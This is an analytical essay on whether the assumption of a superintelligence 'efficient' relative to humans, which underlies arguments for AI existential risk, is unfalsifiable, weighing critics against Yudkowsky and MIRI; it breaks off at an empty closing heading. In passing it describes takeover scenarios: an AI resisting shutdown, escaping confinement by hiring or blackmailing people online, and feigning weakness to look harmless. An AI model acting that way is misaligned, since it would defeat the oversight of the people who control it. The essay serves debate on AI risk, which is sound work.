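# Is the Assumption of Superhuman Efficiency Unfalsifiable? An Objection to Arguments for AI Risk

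## What it means to assume that no human can foresee an agent's errors

Some arguments that advanced AI could destroy or permanently disempower humanity assume an AI so capable that no human can foresee its mistakes or improve on its plans. Critics call this assumption unfalsifiable because, they say, no observation could count against it. In their view, the AI works like magic in these arguments, since a defender could afterwards explain anything it did as the clever thing to do.

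The arguments concern superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the usual reasoning. People find it hard to specify exactly what they want from a machine. A machine with almost any goal has reason to keep itself running and to gather resources, since both help with nearly everything. It may also improve its own intelligence, perhaps quickly. When its operators notice that it is not doing what they meant and try to switch it off or change its goals, it resists. The disputed assumption enters at the last step, which holds that a superintelligence would probably anticipate and counter whatever its operators tried.

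Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and theorist of AI risk, gave the assumption a fairly exact form in the mid-2010s on Arbital, a wiki that covered AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend). Objections of this kind date from about the same time. In 2015 Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, compared appeals to an AI's long-range cunning with the religious reply that God may have reasons for permitting evil that lie beyond human understanding. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, objected that the arguments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Yudkowsky wrote with Nate Soares, are unfalsifiable. Their main target is the book's theory of what AIs will want, and an objection to that theory does not automatically apply to a theory of how few mistakes an AI will make.

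### Two definitions

Yudkowsky calls an agent "efficient" relative to a person in some domain if it makes no error there that the person could systematically predict. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* treats beliefs and actions separately.

Epistemic efficiency concerns beliefs: the observer cannot predict in which direction the agent's estimates will be wrong. Yudkowsky puts this in words, but it goes easily into symbols. Let *x* be the true value of some quantity, *a* the agent's estimate of it, and *K* everything the observer knows, including the estimate once the agent has announced it. Then

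$$E[\,a - x \mid K\,] = 0$$

where *E* stands for the average over all the possibilities that the observer's knowledge leaves open. The error itself, *a* − *x*, will hardly ever be zero. The observer's best guess at the error is zero, which means that someone who hears the estimate has no grounds for nudging it up or down.

A short piece of probability theory shows where the zero comes from. Suppose the agent knows everything the observer knows and more besides; call this larger stock of knowledge *K*⁺. Suppose too that it reasons correctly, so that its estimate is the average value of *x* given all of *K*⁺. By the law of iterated expectations, if the observer averages over everything the agent might know, the result is the observer's own estimate:

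$$E[\,a \mid K\,] = E[\,E[x \mid K^{+}] \mid K\,] = E[\,x \mid K\,]$$

and the expected error vanishes. Correct reasoning is what most people have in mind when they grant an AI great intelligence. The other supposition, that the agent has all the observer's information, is easier to overlook. Someone who flips a coin, sees heads and hides it under a cup knows that an agent giving heads a 50% chance has set the figure too low, and no amount of intelligence in the agent will change that. So the definition makes sense for reasoning from shared evidence, and fails if it has to cover secrets. Yudkowsky's wording leans the same way: any thought process that lets a human predict the error, he writes, should be accessible to the superintelligence as well.

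A commenter on the Arbital page tries to derive efficiency from weaker assumptions. The commenter argues that a superintelligence would not knowingly keep a bias and by definition predicts the remaining errors in its own estimates better than humans can, so it would already have found and removed any error that a human could predict. But an agent can be better than humans at spotting its own errors overall and still miss a few that a human catches. The argument works only if the agent misses none of those, which assumes efficiency again, now in the agent's knowledge of itself.

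Instrumental efficiency concerns actions: the agent's plan serves the agent's own goals at least as well as any plan the observer can think of. Let *U* be the agent's utility function (a score for how much it prefers each outcome), *p* the plan it chooses, and *q* any rival plan that the observer can think of and the agent could carry out. Then

$$E[\,U(p) \mid K\,] \;\ge\; E[\,U(q) \mid K\,] \quad \text{for every such } q$$

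Here *K* includes the fact that the agent chose *p*, so an observer who had ranked *q* higher must reconsider that ranking after seeing the choice. The inequality allows for plans better than *p* that nobody has thought of.

The scoring uses only the agent's preferences. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives an example. Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, while Bob has the opposite tastes. Getting a pineapple pizza is a failure for Alice and a success for Bob. An observer who does not know what an agent wants therefore cannot say that it has made an error.

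Nothing said so far implies that such an agent exists or ever will. Critics of the assumption are attacking the efficiency premise, the empirical claim that some future AI will be efficient relative to all humans across the domains that matter. Among other things, this AI would have to be able to learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that a human or a human institution uses, and to search at least as wide a range of strategies as humans can. Otherwise humans could sometimes find the truth, or the best plan, when the AI could not.

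### Hydrogen atoms and paperclips

The Sun contains about 10⁵⁷ hydrogen atoms, and nobody supposes that a superintelligence would know the exact number for any star. An estimate that was off by 1% would miss by about 10⁵⁵ atoms. Yudkowsky claims that no human should expect to know beforehand that the superintelligence will overestimate the number by 10%. If a human has a good reason to expect this, the superintelligence can find the same reason and correct its estimate.

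In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, also in the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares retell the example with highly advanced aliens in place of the AI. They add a deliberately bad reason to doubt the aliens' figure, which is that the aliens will probably overlook how light hydrogen atoms are and so guess about 10% low. Hardly anyone would accept this, because a civilisation thousands of years ahead of ours has surely taken into account anything that occurs to a person within seconds.

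The standard example for actions is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible. Someone argues that it would adopt plan X, which yields *M* paperclips. A listener notices that plan Y would yield *N* paperclips, and that *N* is larger than *M*. If the AI is instrumentally efficient relative to the listener, then one of these must hold:

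- The AI will not choose X.
- The AI chooses X, and Y had a flaw that the listener missed.
- The AI chooses X, and X yields more paperclips than the listener expected.

The AI won't necessarily choose Y, because some plan Z may beat both X and Y. For ordinary conversation, Yudkowsky recommends saying simply that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't do X, because Y would produce more paperclips.

The critics' suspicion is easiest to understand when the AI does choose X. The listener had judged X inferior, but after seeing the AI choose it, concludes that this judgement was wrong. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* sets out this inference for Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov. If an onlooker expects move *x* and Deep Blue plays *z*, its search must have given *z* the higher expected utility, EU[*z*] > EU[*x*]. The onlooker should therefore think better of both *z* and Deep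 Blue's prospects in the game. That expectation about the result can still turn out wrong, even if nobody could predict the moves. The inference is reasonable for Deep Blue because the program has a record of winning. An AI that nobody has built has no record, and a believer who reasoned about it in the same way could excuse a real mistake as a brilliant move.

### Efficient agents can still be wrong

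Efficiency is much weaker than omniscience, though one of Yudkowsky's own images makes the two easy to confuse. Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares a paperclip maximiser to a time machine that looks ahead to how many paperclips would result from each possible output, and always emits the output that leads to the most. Yudkowsky adds that the time machine is strictly more powerful than any real superintelligence. For example, it could instantly produce a 4096-bit encryption key by "knowing" which string of bits works. An efficient agent might never break the key, since it only has to match or beat the best approach a human could suggest.

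He offers the image to stop people imagining that they could talk the machine out of its goal, and he warns against using it to gauge capability. A critic can fairly complain that "time machine" suggests magic. *The Power of Intelligence*, an online essay, notes that people often assume implicitly that a superintelligence's power would be practically unlimited, although the laws of physics would bind it like anything else. The same complaint applies to that assumption, which neither definition of efficiency supports.

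Chess shows how an agent can be both efficient and beatable. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, is instrumentally efficient relative to most people, who should not expect to find better moves than his unaided. He is not efficient relative to Stockfish, a chess program, and may play losing moves against it. An amateur can be quite sure that Carlsen will lose to Stockfish without being able to identify the losing move.

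An agent can be better than humans without being efficient. A moderately stronger chess player usually beats a weaker one but still makes blunders that the weaker player correctly recognises. Yudkowsky and Soares write that efficiency requires a gap wide enough that when a move looks bad to the weaker player, the weaker player doubts their own analysis instead. Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* allows for an AI whose play shocks human masters but whose strange weak spots sometimes lead it to make moves the masters can see are wrong. That AI is strongly superhuman but not efficient. Conversely, a perfect tic-tac-toe player is efficient relative to everyone, because no one can improve on its play, but it is not superhuman, because a person can learn to play perfectly after a little practice.

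### Efficient for whom, and at what?

Efficiency is defined relative to an observer and a domain, so calling an agent "efficient" without naming both is incomplete. An ordinary person should treat a modern chess program as efficient at chess and assume, when a move looks like a mistake, that they have misread the position. When Yudkowsky wrote the Arbital page, he did not extend this claim to humanity as a whole. He thought even the best programs were not yet so strong that every apparent error had to be a good move, and that a human might still sometimes have found a better one.

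People can still judge what the same program will do outside the game. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice cannot foresee all of a chess program's options on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. That page addresses the related question of whether people can imagine everything an agent might do.

The closest large-scale example of epistemic efficiency is the price of a heavily traded share. The price is often wrong, but hardly anyone can reliably predict which direction it will move over the next month. Markets have no equivalent for action, since nobody knows how to get a market to design a nuclear power plant at least as good as the best design a human could propose.

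Companies choose actions, but Yudkowsky denies that they are efficient. When a firm dismisses a chief executive or drops some other policy that outsiders had recognised as a mistake for years, its share price often jumps. Those outsiders could name a plan that served the company's goals better than its own, which instrumental efficiency rules out.

Yudkowsky writes on Arbital that instrumentally efficient agents are unknown outside very limited domains. The efficiency premise therefore extrapolates a long way, from board games with fixed rules and an agreed score to the world at large, and from one amateur chess player to all humans. These games show that efficiency is a coherent property and that machines can have it, but they give much weaker grounds for expecting it in politics or biology.

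### What the premise does in a debate

People usually invoke the premise in response to a claim that the AI will make a particular mistake or that humans will stop it with a particular plan.

A comment on the Arbital page calls efficiency a "compact reply" to anyone who says that a very capable AI will pursue a goal in a certain way when a human can think of a better one. Yudkowsky and Soares apply it to the film *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, in which an AI tries to exterminate life by lifting a city into the sky with rockets and dropping it, while robots that the heroes can punch stand guard. Much of the audience can think of a more effective method, and so could OpenAI's GPT-4o, which listed engineering a virus among its suggestions when Yudkowsky and Soares consulted it in December 2024.

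The premise counts equally against hopeful stories and the silly story of doom in that example. Someone might hope to persuade a paperclip maximiser that it would get more paperclips by trading with humans than by using them as raw material. If that were true, an efficient maximiser would trade without being persuaded. If it were false, the attempt would fail, because persuading the maximiser would mean leading it into an error that the speaker could foresee.

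Plans to stop the AI are harder to dismiss. According to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an AI that is efficient relative to human civilisation can use at least any tactic a human can think of, and can anticipate any tactic a human has thought of. So it will have considered that people might notice something is wrong and try to switch it off.

Anticipating a plan is not enough to defeat it. Instrumental efficiency is measured against the other plans open to the agent, so an efficient agent still loses if every available plan loses. A perfect chess player left with only a king will normally lose to any competent amateur who still has a king and queen. On Yudkowsky's scale of abilities, efficiency ensures that the AI sees any opportunity a human sees, but overcoming a great starting disadvantage counts as strongly superhuman performance. The answer "it will have thought of that" is strong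 against a plan that depends on the AI overlooking something anyone could work out. It is weak against a plan that would succeed even if the AI knew every detail, and it has no clear force against a plan that depends on a well-kept secret. In the reasoning that Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct, the superintelligence both anticipates and counters human attempts at control. The claim that it counters them needs the further premise that it has some effective response available.

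Defenders do not always need to assume efficiency. The commenter who praises it as a compact reply also concedes that it is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires, and Arbital lists it as a sufficient but not necessary condition for these abilities.

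## The charge that superintelligence is treated as magic

Knowing that an AI is efficient lets an observer predict which mistakes it will avoid, but not what it can achieve. Critics think that when defenders are asked how an AI confined to a server would overpower eight billion people, they answer that it is smarter than people, so it will find a way. The critics complain that this answer gives no mechanism and has no limit, because it would explain equally well how an AI could move the Moon or bankrupt a company.

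### An explanation without a mechanism

In *The Futility of Intelligence*, XiXiDu, a pseudonymous contributor to LessWrong (a forum that hosted much of the early argument about AI risk), suggests replacing "intelligence" with "magic" in the sentence "Superhuman intelligence is able to use the internet to gain physical manipulators". XiXiDu argues that the new sentence conveys exactly as much as the old one, since both fit the same set of outcomes. Statements that name a procedure pass this test. For example, it is an explanation to say that a computer sorted a list with the quicksort algorithm, but not to say that a thinking machine sorted it.

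A commenter replied that "intelligent" explains an outcome in the same way "fast" does. Saying that a cheetah will win a race because it is fast leaves out its muscles and metabolism, but it does rule out other explanations, such as a head start or opponents who aren't trying. Likewise, saying that the Confederate general Robert E. Lee won battles because he was intelligent rules out superior numbers and luck as the explanation.

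That is true, but luck and skill can be hard to tell apart. Another commenter imagined a general who wins four evenly matched battles in a row and credits his own genius. One in sixteen generals who were no better than their opponents would have the same record by chance. If half of all generals were so good that they always won, four wins would make it 94% likely that this general was one of them. If only one in a hundred were that good, the figure would be about 14%. The commenter thought that intelligence was real and useful, but objected to people treating "being smarter" as a basic property that produces results by itself, when it ought to be a summary of many details about how a mind works.

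Others extended the complaint to the way people imagine AI coming into existence. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How to Study Unsafe AGI's safely* wrote that believers picture a superhuman intelligence arising from unspecified methods, and leave out the work, the problems solved along the way and the diminishing returns. This omission, the commenter argued, makes it seem natural to them that the AI would build a still greater intelligence within days. The commenter thought people had come to believe in gods through the same habit. According to *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, believers see intelligence as something like a cornucopia that pours out novelty.

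The charge is still current. Davies (2025), in *Yudkowsky and Soares' Book Is Empty*, complained that the two men call future machines all-knowing and all-powerful without evidence. It is unfair to say they call the machines all-knowing, since an efficient AI could still miscount the atoms in a star by an enormous number. The demand for evidence that the machines would be so powerful is harder to answer.

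### Intelligence without limit

Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People", is the text of a talk that the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb. His main target was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had brought the case for AI risk to a wide public. Cegłowski called the belief "Religion 2.0". He said that committed atheists imagine building an omnipotent and omniscient entity, and so reach the comforts of faith without starting from God. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu also drew a comparison with theology. Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but inaccessible to experiment "given our current technology". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) quoted this line without the words "given our current technology", which made his complaint about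 the technology of 2016 seem permanent.

Several of Cegłowski's arguments involve animals and castaways, and they are stronger than they sound. Stephen Hawking could not have talked an unwilling cat into a carrier, however well he understood cats. Einstein could have used force, but force has nothing to do with intelligence, and he might still have failed. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to massacre emus, but the birds scattered and defeated them. The castaways in the American sitcom *Gilligan's Island* included a brilliant professor but could not build a boat. In these cases, the more intelligent party either had no way to succeed or needed something besides intelligence.

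The technology writer Kevin Kelly attacked the missing limit directly. In *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), an essay for WIRED, he listed five assumptions behind the expectation of a takeover by superhuman AI and found no evidence for any of them:

1. AI is already getting smarter than humans, at an exponential rate.
2. People will make AI into a general-purpose intelligence like their own.
3. People can make human intelligence in silicon.
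4. Intelligence can grow without limit.
5. An exploding superintelligence could solve most of humanity's problems.

Kelly argues that intelligence is presumably finite, since temperature, space, time and speed all are. He then asks what evidence there is that the limit is above human intelligence: "Why can't we be at the maximum?" Nobody knows whether space is finite, but he is probably right that intelligence has a limit.

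A limit can be very high, though. Nothing travels faster than light, but light is about a million times faster than a passenger jet, which flies about nine times as fast as a cheetah runs. Cegłowski makes the same point by comparing a cheetah with a motorcycle. He grants that no physical law caps intelligence at the human level, and that the smartest possible mind might be twice or sixty thousand times as smart as people. Kelly also allows that he could be wrong, and he supports work on giving AI values that match ours.

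The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues that improving a mind at one skill makes it worse at others, which would imply a low ceiling. He concludes that a mind better than humans at everything would be a free lunch, a phrase he borrows from a family of mathematical theorems. These imply that, averaged over all possible problems, no search method does better than any other. For example, if a prize is equally likely to be in any of three boxes, no order of opening them is better than any other. Hoel adds an analogy from biology, where no organism outcompetes all others in every environment. A blogger called Kaura sets out his argument in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to both Hoel and Kelly.

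The theorems are sound but give his conclusion little support. They average over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to exploit, while the real world is full of patterns. If the prize is usually in the left-hand box, a searcher who opens that box first will usually find it sooner. The theorems also don't rule out broad superiority, such as that of humans over lizards at a huge variety of tasks. Large language models have also weakened the case for specialists, since one network now handles many kinds of work.

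Kaura points out that human mental abilities tend to rise together, and that biology limits brains in ways that do not apply to computers, such as the need for a baby's head to fit through the birth canal. Kaura concedes that an AI could not optimise everything, but thinks it would only have to surpass humans at the skills that matter for controlling events. Human civilisation already comes fairly close to Hoel's impossible organism. Tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, might survive a catastrophe that killed every human, but people could rid a square kilometre of tardigrades if they wanted to.

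### A better planner needs a plan that works

The charge of magic is strongest when it grants the AI everything that efficiency implies. It can then run as follows:

1. The argument for AI risk concludes that an AI with the wrong goals would defeat human attempts to stop it.
2. The main reason given is that the AI would be better than any human at finding plans.
3. A better planner wins only if some plan open to it would work, and if it can find that plan with the time, data and computing power it has.
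4. Whether such a plan exists depends on the world: on physics, on what the AI controls at the start and on what its opponents do.
5. Defenders lack sufficient evidence about the world, and infer the winning plan from the AI's intelligence.
6. "Intelligence" therefore supplies whatever power their conclusion requires, as magic does in a story.

A little notation shows why the claim about the world is indispensable. Let *S* be the set of all plans open to the agent, *H* the set of those that the observer can think of, and *w*(*q*) the chance that plan *q* wins. As before, *K* is what the observer knows and *E* the average over the possibilities that this leaves open. If the agent cares only about winning and chooses plan *p*, then

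$$\max_{q \in H} E[\,w(q) \mid K\,] \;\le\; E[\,w(p) \mid K\,] \;\le\; E\big[\max_{q \in S} w(q) \,\big|\, K\big]$$

Efficiency supplies the left-hand inequality, which is a lower bound. The right-hand inequality holds for any agent, since none can do better than its best option. If the best escape plan a human can devise has a 1% chance of working, efficiency implies that the AI's chance is at least 1%. It could be 2% or 99%, depending on what other plans exist.

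The real dispute is over step 5, because there defenders make a claim about the world. Arbital's *rich domain* calls a domain rich, relative to humans, if its possible strategies are too numerous and irregular for people to search for all the best ones, and if people cannot easily prove from its known rules that some goal is out of reach. The scale runs from tic-tac-toe on paper, the least rich, to the real world, the richest.

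Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* illustrates the idea with a chess game between human players. Besides moving the pieces, a player could annoy the opponent, bribe the referees, or secretly switch pieces. Near the end of the list, the player makes some poorly designed circuits act as a radio, connects to a nearby wireless network and builds a smarter agent on the internet. That agent creates molecular nanotechnology and remakes the universe to look as if the player had won.

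Cheats have tried the early items on that list, but the last one combines several feats that nobody has shown to be possible. Calling the domain rich means only that people cannot easily rule out a winning plan, which is much weaker than showing that one exists. Arbital makes the fairly modest claim that, for nearly any superintelligence, people should assume at least a one-in-three chance that they cannot foresee all its options. It also concedes that some physical influences are useless for control, such as a thrown pebble's gravitational pull on the Moon.

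### Chaos, hard problems and slow experiments

Some limits on planning apply however clever the planner is. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Suppose that a forecaster begins with a measurement error δ₀, that errors grow at rate λ, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ. The forecast then lasts for a time

$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta_0}$$

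The length of a useful forecast grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so better instruments extend it very little. Suppose that errors double every two days in a simplified atmosphere, and that an error of 5 °C is tolerable. If the initial temperatures are accurate to within 0.1 °C, the forecast lasts about 11 days. Instruments a thousand times more precise add 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds 20 more. Forecasting the temperature a year ahead would require knowing today's temperatures to within about 6 × 10⁻⁵⁵ °C. No instrument could do that, and the real atmosphere is even harder to forecast because errors at small scales grow faster.

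Even for a superintelligence, the time over which a chaotic system can be predicted would grow only logarithmically with the precision of its measurements. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* accepts that prediction has real limits but concludes that AI could still substantially improve on human intelligence. Many plans don't need a long forecast. People put roofs on houses, for example, without knowing next March's weather. An agent that keeps measuring can also correct small deviations before they grow, which is how control systems hold turbulent plasma in place inside experimental fusion reactors. But corrections require continued access, which gives opponents time to notice. If human affairs are chaotic in the way weather is, an AI could not say one sentence to an official and count on it causing a particular riot three years later.

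Other problems are hard because they take too much computation. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, concedes that all the computing power in the universe could not crack a 2048-bit RSA key by brute force. RSA is an encryption method that relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into two secret primes. For a key of this size, a brute-force search might have to test around 10³⁰⁸ candidates. If every atom in the observable universe (roughly 10⁸⁰) had tested 10²⁰ candidates a second since the Big Bang, they would have covered about 10¹¹⁸.

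However, brute force is a poor way to attack RSA, and a large enough quantum computer would break the key quickly. Sorting, which a reader raised in a comment under Kaura's post, is a cleaner example. Each comparison between two items has two possible answers, so *k* comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orderings. A list of *N* items has *N*! orderings, so sorting it by comparison takes at least log₂(*N*!) comparisons in the worst case. For a million items, this minimum is about 18.5 million, however intelligent the sorter is.

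Hard problems protect people from an AI only if the AI can't get around them. For example, a thief doesn't need to factor an encryption key if an employee will sell the password.

Kelly raises a different obstacle, which is that experiments take time and equipment. He uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He points out that cells metabolise at their own pace, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Suppose researchers developing a drug spend six years on analysis and design and four waiting for cells and patients to respond. An AI that thought infinitely fast would cut the ten years to four, a speedup of two and a half times. To do better, it would have to run more trials in parallel or choose them so well that it needed fewer.

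Kelly's collider example goes a little too far, because a better physicist might find something in old data that everyone else had missed. But old data contain only a limited amount of information. For example, a hundred tosses leave a coin's bias uncertain by about five percentage points, whoever studies them.

Efficiency is relative, so it is compatible with all these limits. The limits count against omniscience and omnipotence, which defenders say they never claimed. MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply to the computer scientist Ernest Davis, notes that Bostrom does not call intelligence infinite, and that an AI "need not be magical or all-powerful" to have the kind of advantage over humans that humans have over chimpanzees. The comparison shows that limited abilities can be decisive, but it leaves open whether an AI would gain such an advantage when it starts out on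 machines that people own and can unplug.

### Plans that nobody foresaw

A plan can obey the laws of physics even if nobody could have described it in advance. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers a sceptical AI researcher and observes that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have "magic" from the viewpoint of 1517, in the sense that it has strategies people in 1517 could not have recognised as strategies. A commander of that time who watched an enemy army respond instantly to events fifty miles away would not have guessed that it was using radio.

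Surprising solutions do not even require intelligence. Arbital mentions an evolutionary algorithm, which is a program that improves designs by random variation and selection. The algorithm made a clock circuit by turning transistors into a radio.

*Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* grants that no intelligence can override physics, but gives examples of human feats that seem to. Trevor Rainbolt, known for working out where photographs were taken, correctly placed a picture of plain blue sky in Indonesia. Such feats are a good reason to distrust one's sense of what is impossible, but not to think that there is an undiscovered way to achieve every goal. The post also cites the drug lord Joaquín Guzmán, who ran his empire from prison, as a warning to anyone who hopes to confine a superintelligence. But Guzmán had an organisation outside, which a newly built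 AI might not have.

Defenders can often answer the charge by naming a way the AI could reach its goal. MIRI's reply to Cegłowski argues that an AI could get Hawking's cat into a carrier by hiring someone through TaskRabbit, an online marketplace for odd jobs. Anyone can check that software with an internet connection can trade shares, rent computers and employ freelancers, and that people, unlike cats, can be persuaded, paid or blackmailed through text alone.

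MIRI's answer to Cegłowski's *Gilligan's Island* argument is weaker. MIRI compares a rack of servers to several villages of Einsteins who share every new insight instantly. This answers the objection that a lone genius achieves little. But Cegłowski also imagined Intel's best chip designers stranded together on a desert island without factories. An AI on the internet is much better placed, though it still depends on factories that people run until it has some of its own.

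*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* goes further and questions whether a superintelligence's plans would be so strange. It argues that a superintelligence asked to make paperclips would probably reinvent much of what people already know, such as building at scale and putting factories near energy and materials, and do it faster and more efficiently. That may well be right for paperclips. A superintelligence that worked this way wouldn't be magic, but it could still do great harm by familiar methods.

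### Where unlimited power gets in

A defender who uses efficiency only to reject a predicted blunder does not assume that a superintelligence has unlimited power, and could be right even if many systems were chaotic and many codes unbreakable. Predicting that the AI would win requires more, and how much more depends on the position it starts from. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* suggests that Carlsen would probably beat you even if he started without one of his rooks. This is plausible because strong players have often won with that handicap. There is no comparable record for an AI against a civilisation, so defenders have to argue from particular routes, such as money, persuasion or hacking, and the prediction is as good as the evidence that the AI could use them. Critics may find that evidence weak, but an argument that depends on it does not treat superintelligence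 as magic.

The claim "I can't say how, but it would probably find something" is harder to judge. It is a sensible assumption for someone designing a safeguard, because an engineer should not expect to have thought of every possible attack. The richness of the real world supports that caution, but it does not support near-certainty that humans would lose. Someone who cannot rule out a winning plan might reasonably put the probability of one at 10% or at 90%.

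A scenario treats superintelligence as unlimited power when it skips steps that intelligence cannot replace. Cegłowski quotes one from Bostrom in which an AI secretly builds tiny replicators, and then nanofactories all over the globe start producing nerve gas or "target-seeking mosquito-like missiles" at the same moment. Even if physics permits all of this, the AI would have to design the devices, test them, fix the ones that failed and spread them across the planet before anyone noticed. Superhuman intelligence is a good reason to expect better designs, but it doesn't follow that they would work without testing.

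## What "unfalsifiable" can mean, and which sense applies

Even if a defender names plausible routes to power and accepts every physical limit on them, critics can still ask what would prove the defender wrong. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) told people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity that their position is "non-scientific" and asked, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that danger was near. By his account, they mostly reply that he can't prove it won't happen.

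That reply is worthless as an argument, because nobody can prove that a toaster won't come alive either, and Andreessen thinks AI is no more likely to than a toaster. But "unfalsifiable" can mean that a claim is true by definition, that no observation would contradict it, that its defenders can explain away any failure, or that the evidence doesn't favour it over its rivals. Only some of these complaints apply to the efficiency premise.

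### The definition and the premise

An efficient agent is, by definition, one that makes no error a given person could systematically predict. No observation could refute this definition, because it only fixes how a word is used. If someone finds a predictable error in a program, the program isn't efficient, but the definition is unaffected. Likewise, finding that a person eats ham doesn't refute the definition of "vegetarian".

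The efficiency premise, by contrast, is a claim about the world that could be false. Perhaps every AI will have blind spots that some human can see.

A defender of the premise can easily slip into treating it as a definition. Arbital argues that companies aren't efficient and so aren't superintelligences, which is fine as a classification. But if the defender applies the same rule to every AI that blunders, "superintelligences are efficient" becomes true by definition, and they can no longer use it to predict how a system that greatly outperforms humans will behave. Such a system might still make some mistakes that humans can foresee, so the claim that great ability brings efficiency needs evidence.

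A comment on the Arbital page makes the empirical claim openly, calling efficiency "an extremely plausible thing to expect given enough raw cognitive power". The weak point is "enough", because unless someone specifies how much that is, any AI that makes a foreseeable mistake can be said to have had too little.

A defender of efficiency might therefore be making any of these claims:

- This program is efficient relative to these people in this domain.
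- Any AI above a stated level of ability is efficient relative to all humans.
- Someone will at some point build an AI that is efficient relative to all humans across the domains that matter.

### What the premise rules out

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed in the 1930s that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations. For example, "All swans are white" rules out seeing a black swan. Finding a black swan would prove the claim "There is a black swan somewhere", but no observation could refute it, because people who searched and found none may have looked in the wrong places.

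Critics of grand claims about AI's abilities also use this standard. Mossel (2026) argues that claims of human-level general intelligence in large language models fail Popper's test, partly because nobody can search the training data to verify that a model's findings are new. This objection is weak when a model proves a theorem that mathematicians had long tried and failed to prove.

The claim that a particular program is efficient easily passes Popper's test. Arbital contrasts a chess engine from 1985 with one from 2015. The older engine might lose to a moderately strong amateur, and it might have a noticeable habit, such as moving its queen more than necessary. A few evenings of chess would have disproved the claim that it was efficient relative to that amateur. An ordinary player can find no such habit in the 2015 engine. Yudkowsky also refused to call even the best programs of that time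 efficient relative to all of humanity, which shows that he thought a strong program could lack the property.

Strictly speaking, a single mistake does not contradict the claim that an agent is efficient, since an efficient agent can be wrong as long as nobody could systematically predict how. Even a long run of correctly predicted mistakes might be luck on the predictor's part. But every claim about probabilities has this feature. A fair coin, for example, can land heads a hundred times in a row. Popper proposed that scientists agree to treat sufficiently improbable results as refutations, and statisticians can design tests of efficiency on that basis.

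Claims about actions need more care. The short claim that a paperclip maximiser wouldn't adopt plan X, because plan Y would yield more, rules out X. The fuller claim allows that Y may have hidden flaws and X hidden merits, but it still rules out the maximiser repeatedly choosing plans that do badly when the listener's alternatives would have worked. If a defender makes the short claim beforehand and switches to the fuller one after the maximiser adopts X, the short claim has failed and nobody has yet tested the fuller one.

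"Someone will eventually build an efficient AI" has the same form as "there is a black swan somewhere". No observation by any given date could contradict it, so the critics are right that the open-ended premise is unfalsifiable by Popper's standard. The claim that someone will eventually cure Alzheimer's disease is also unfalsifiable in this sense, yet it is sensible to believe. Such claims need support other than having survived attempts to refute them.

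### Explaining away a blunder

The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that scientists never test a theory entirely on its own. They need auxiliary assumptions, which are further assumptions that connect the theory to something observable. If a theory *T* and its auxiliary assumptions *A* together imply an observation *O*, and *O* fails to occur, then logic says only that something in the package is false:

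$$(T \wedge A) \Rightarrow O, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \neg O \Rightarrow (\neg T \vee \neg A)$$

In the 1840s astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's laws implied. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's laws and dropped the assumption that all the planets affecting its orbit were known. He calculated where an unseen planet should be, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. Mercury's orbit was also slightly off, and he later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain it. Nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory of gravity eventually explained the orbit without it. Both proposals were scientifically respectable because astronomers could test them by looking for the planets.

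Someone who says that an AI has blundered also relies on the auxiliary assumptions that they know what the AI wants, that they have judged its move correctly, and that the AI is the kind of system the premise is about. A defender of the premise can reject any of these. They can say that the AI wanted something else or was playing badly on purpose to look harmless, that the move was secretly clever, or that the system was not yet superintelligent.

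Each of these replies will sometimes be true. The one about goals is the hardest to test, because every agent is instrumentally efficient if we can choose its goal freely. If the goal gives a score of 1 to whatever the agent actually did and 0 to everything else, no other plan can score higher. By that standard, even a stone is perfectly efficient at lying still. The claim that an agent's actions are efficient therefore has content only when someone has stated the goal independently of the actions being judged. The rules of chess define winning, but we have no equivalent for an AI whose goals came out of training and may differ from what its makers intended.

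A defender can fairly reply that a system wasn't yet superintelligent if there is evidence for this besides the blunder. For example, the defender might have named a set of abilities beforehand, and the system might have lacked several. If the blunder is the only evidence, the reply is circular.

### The same problem in finance

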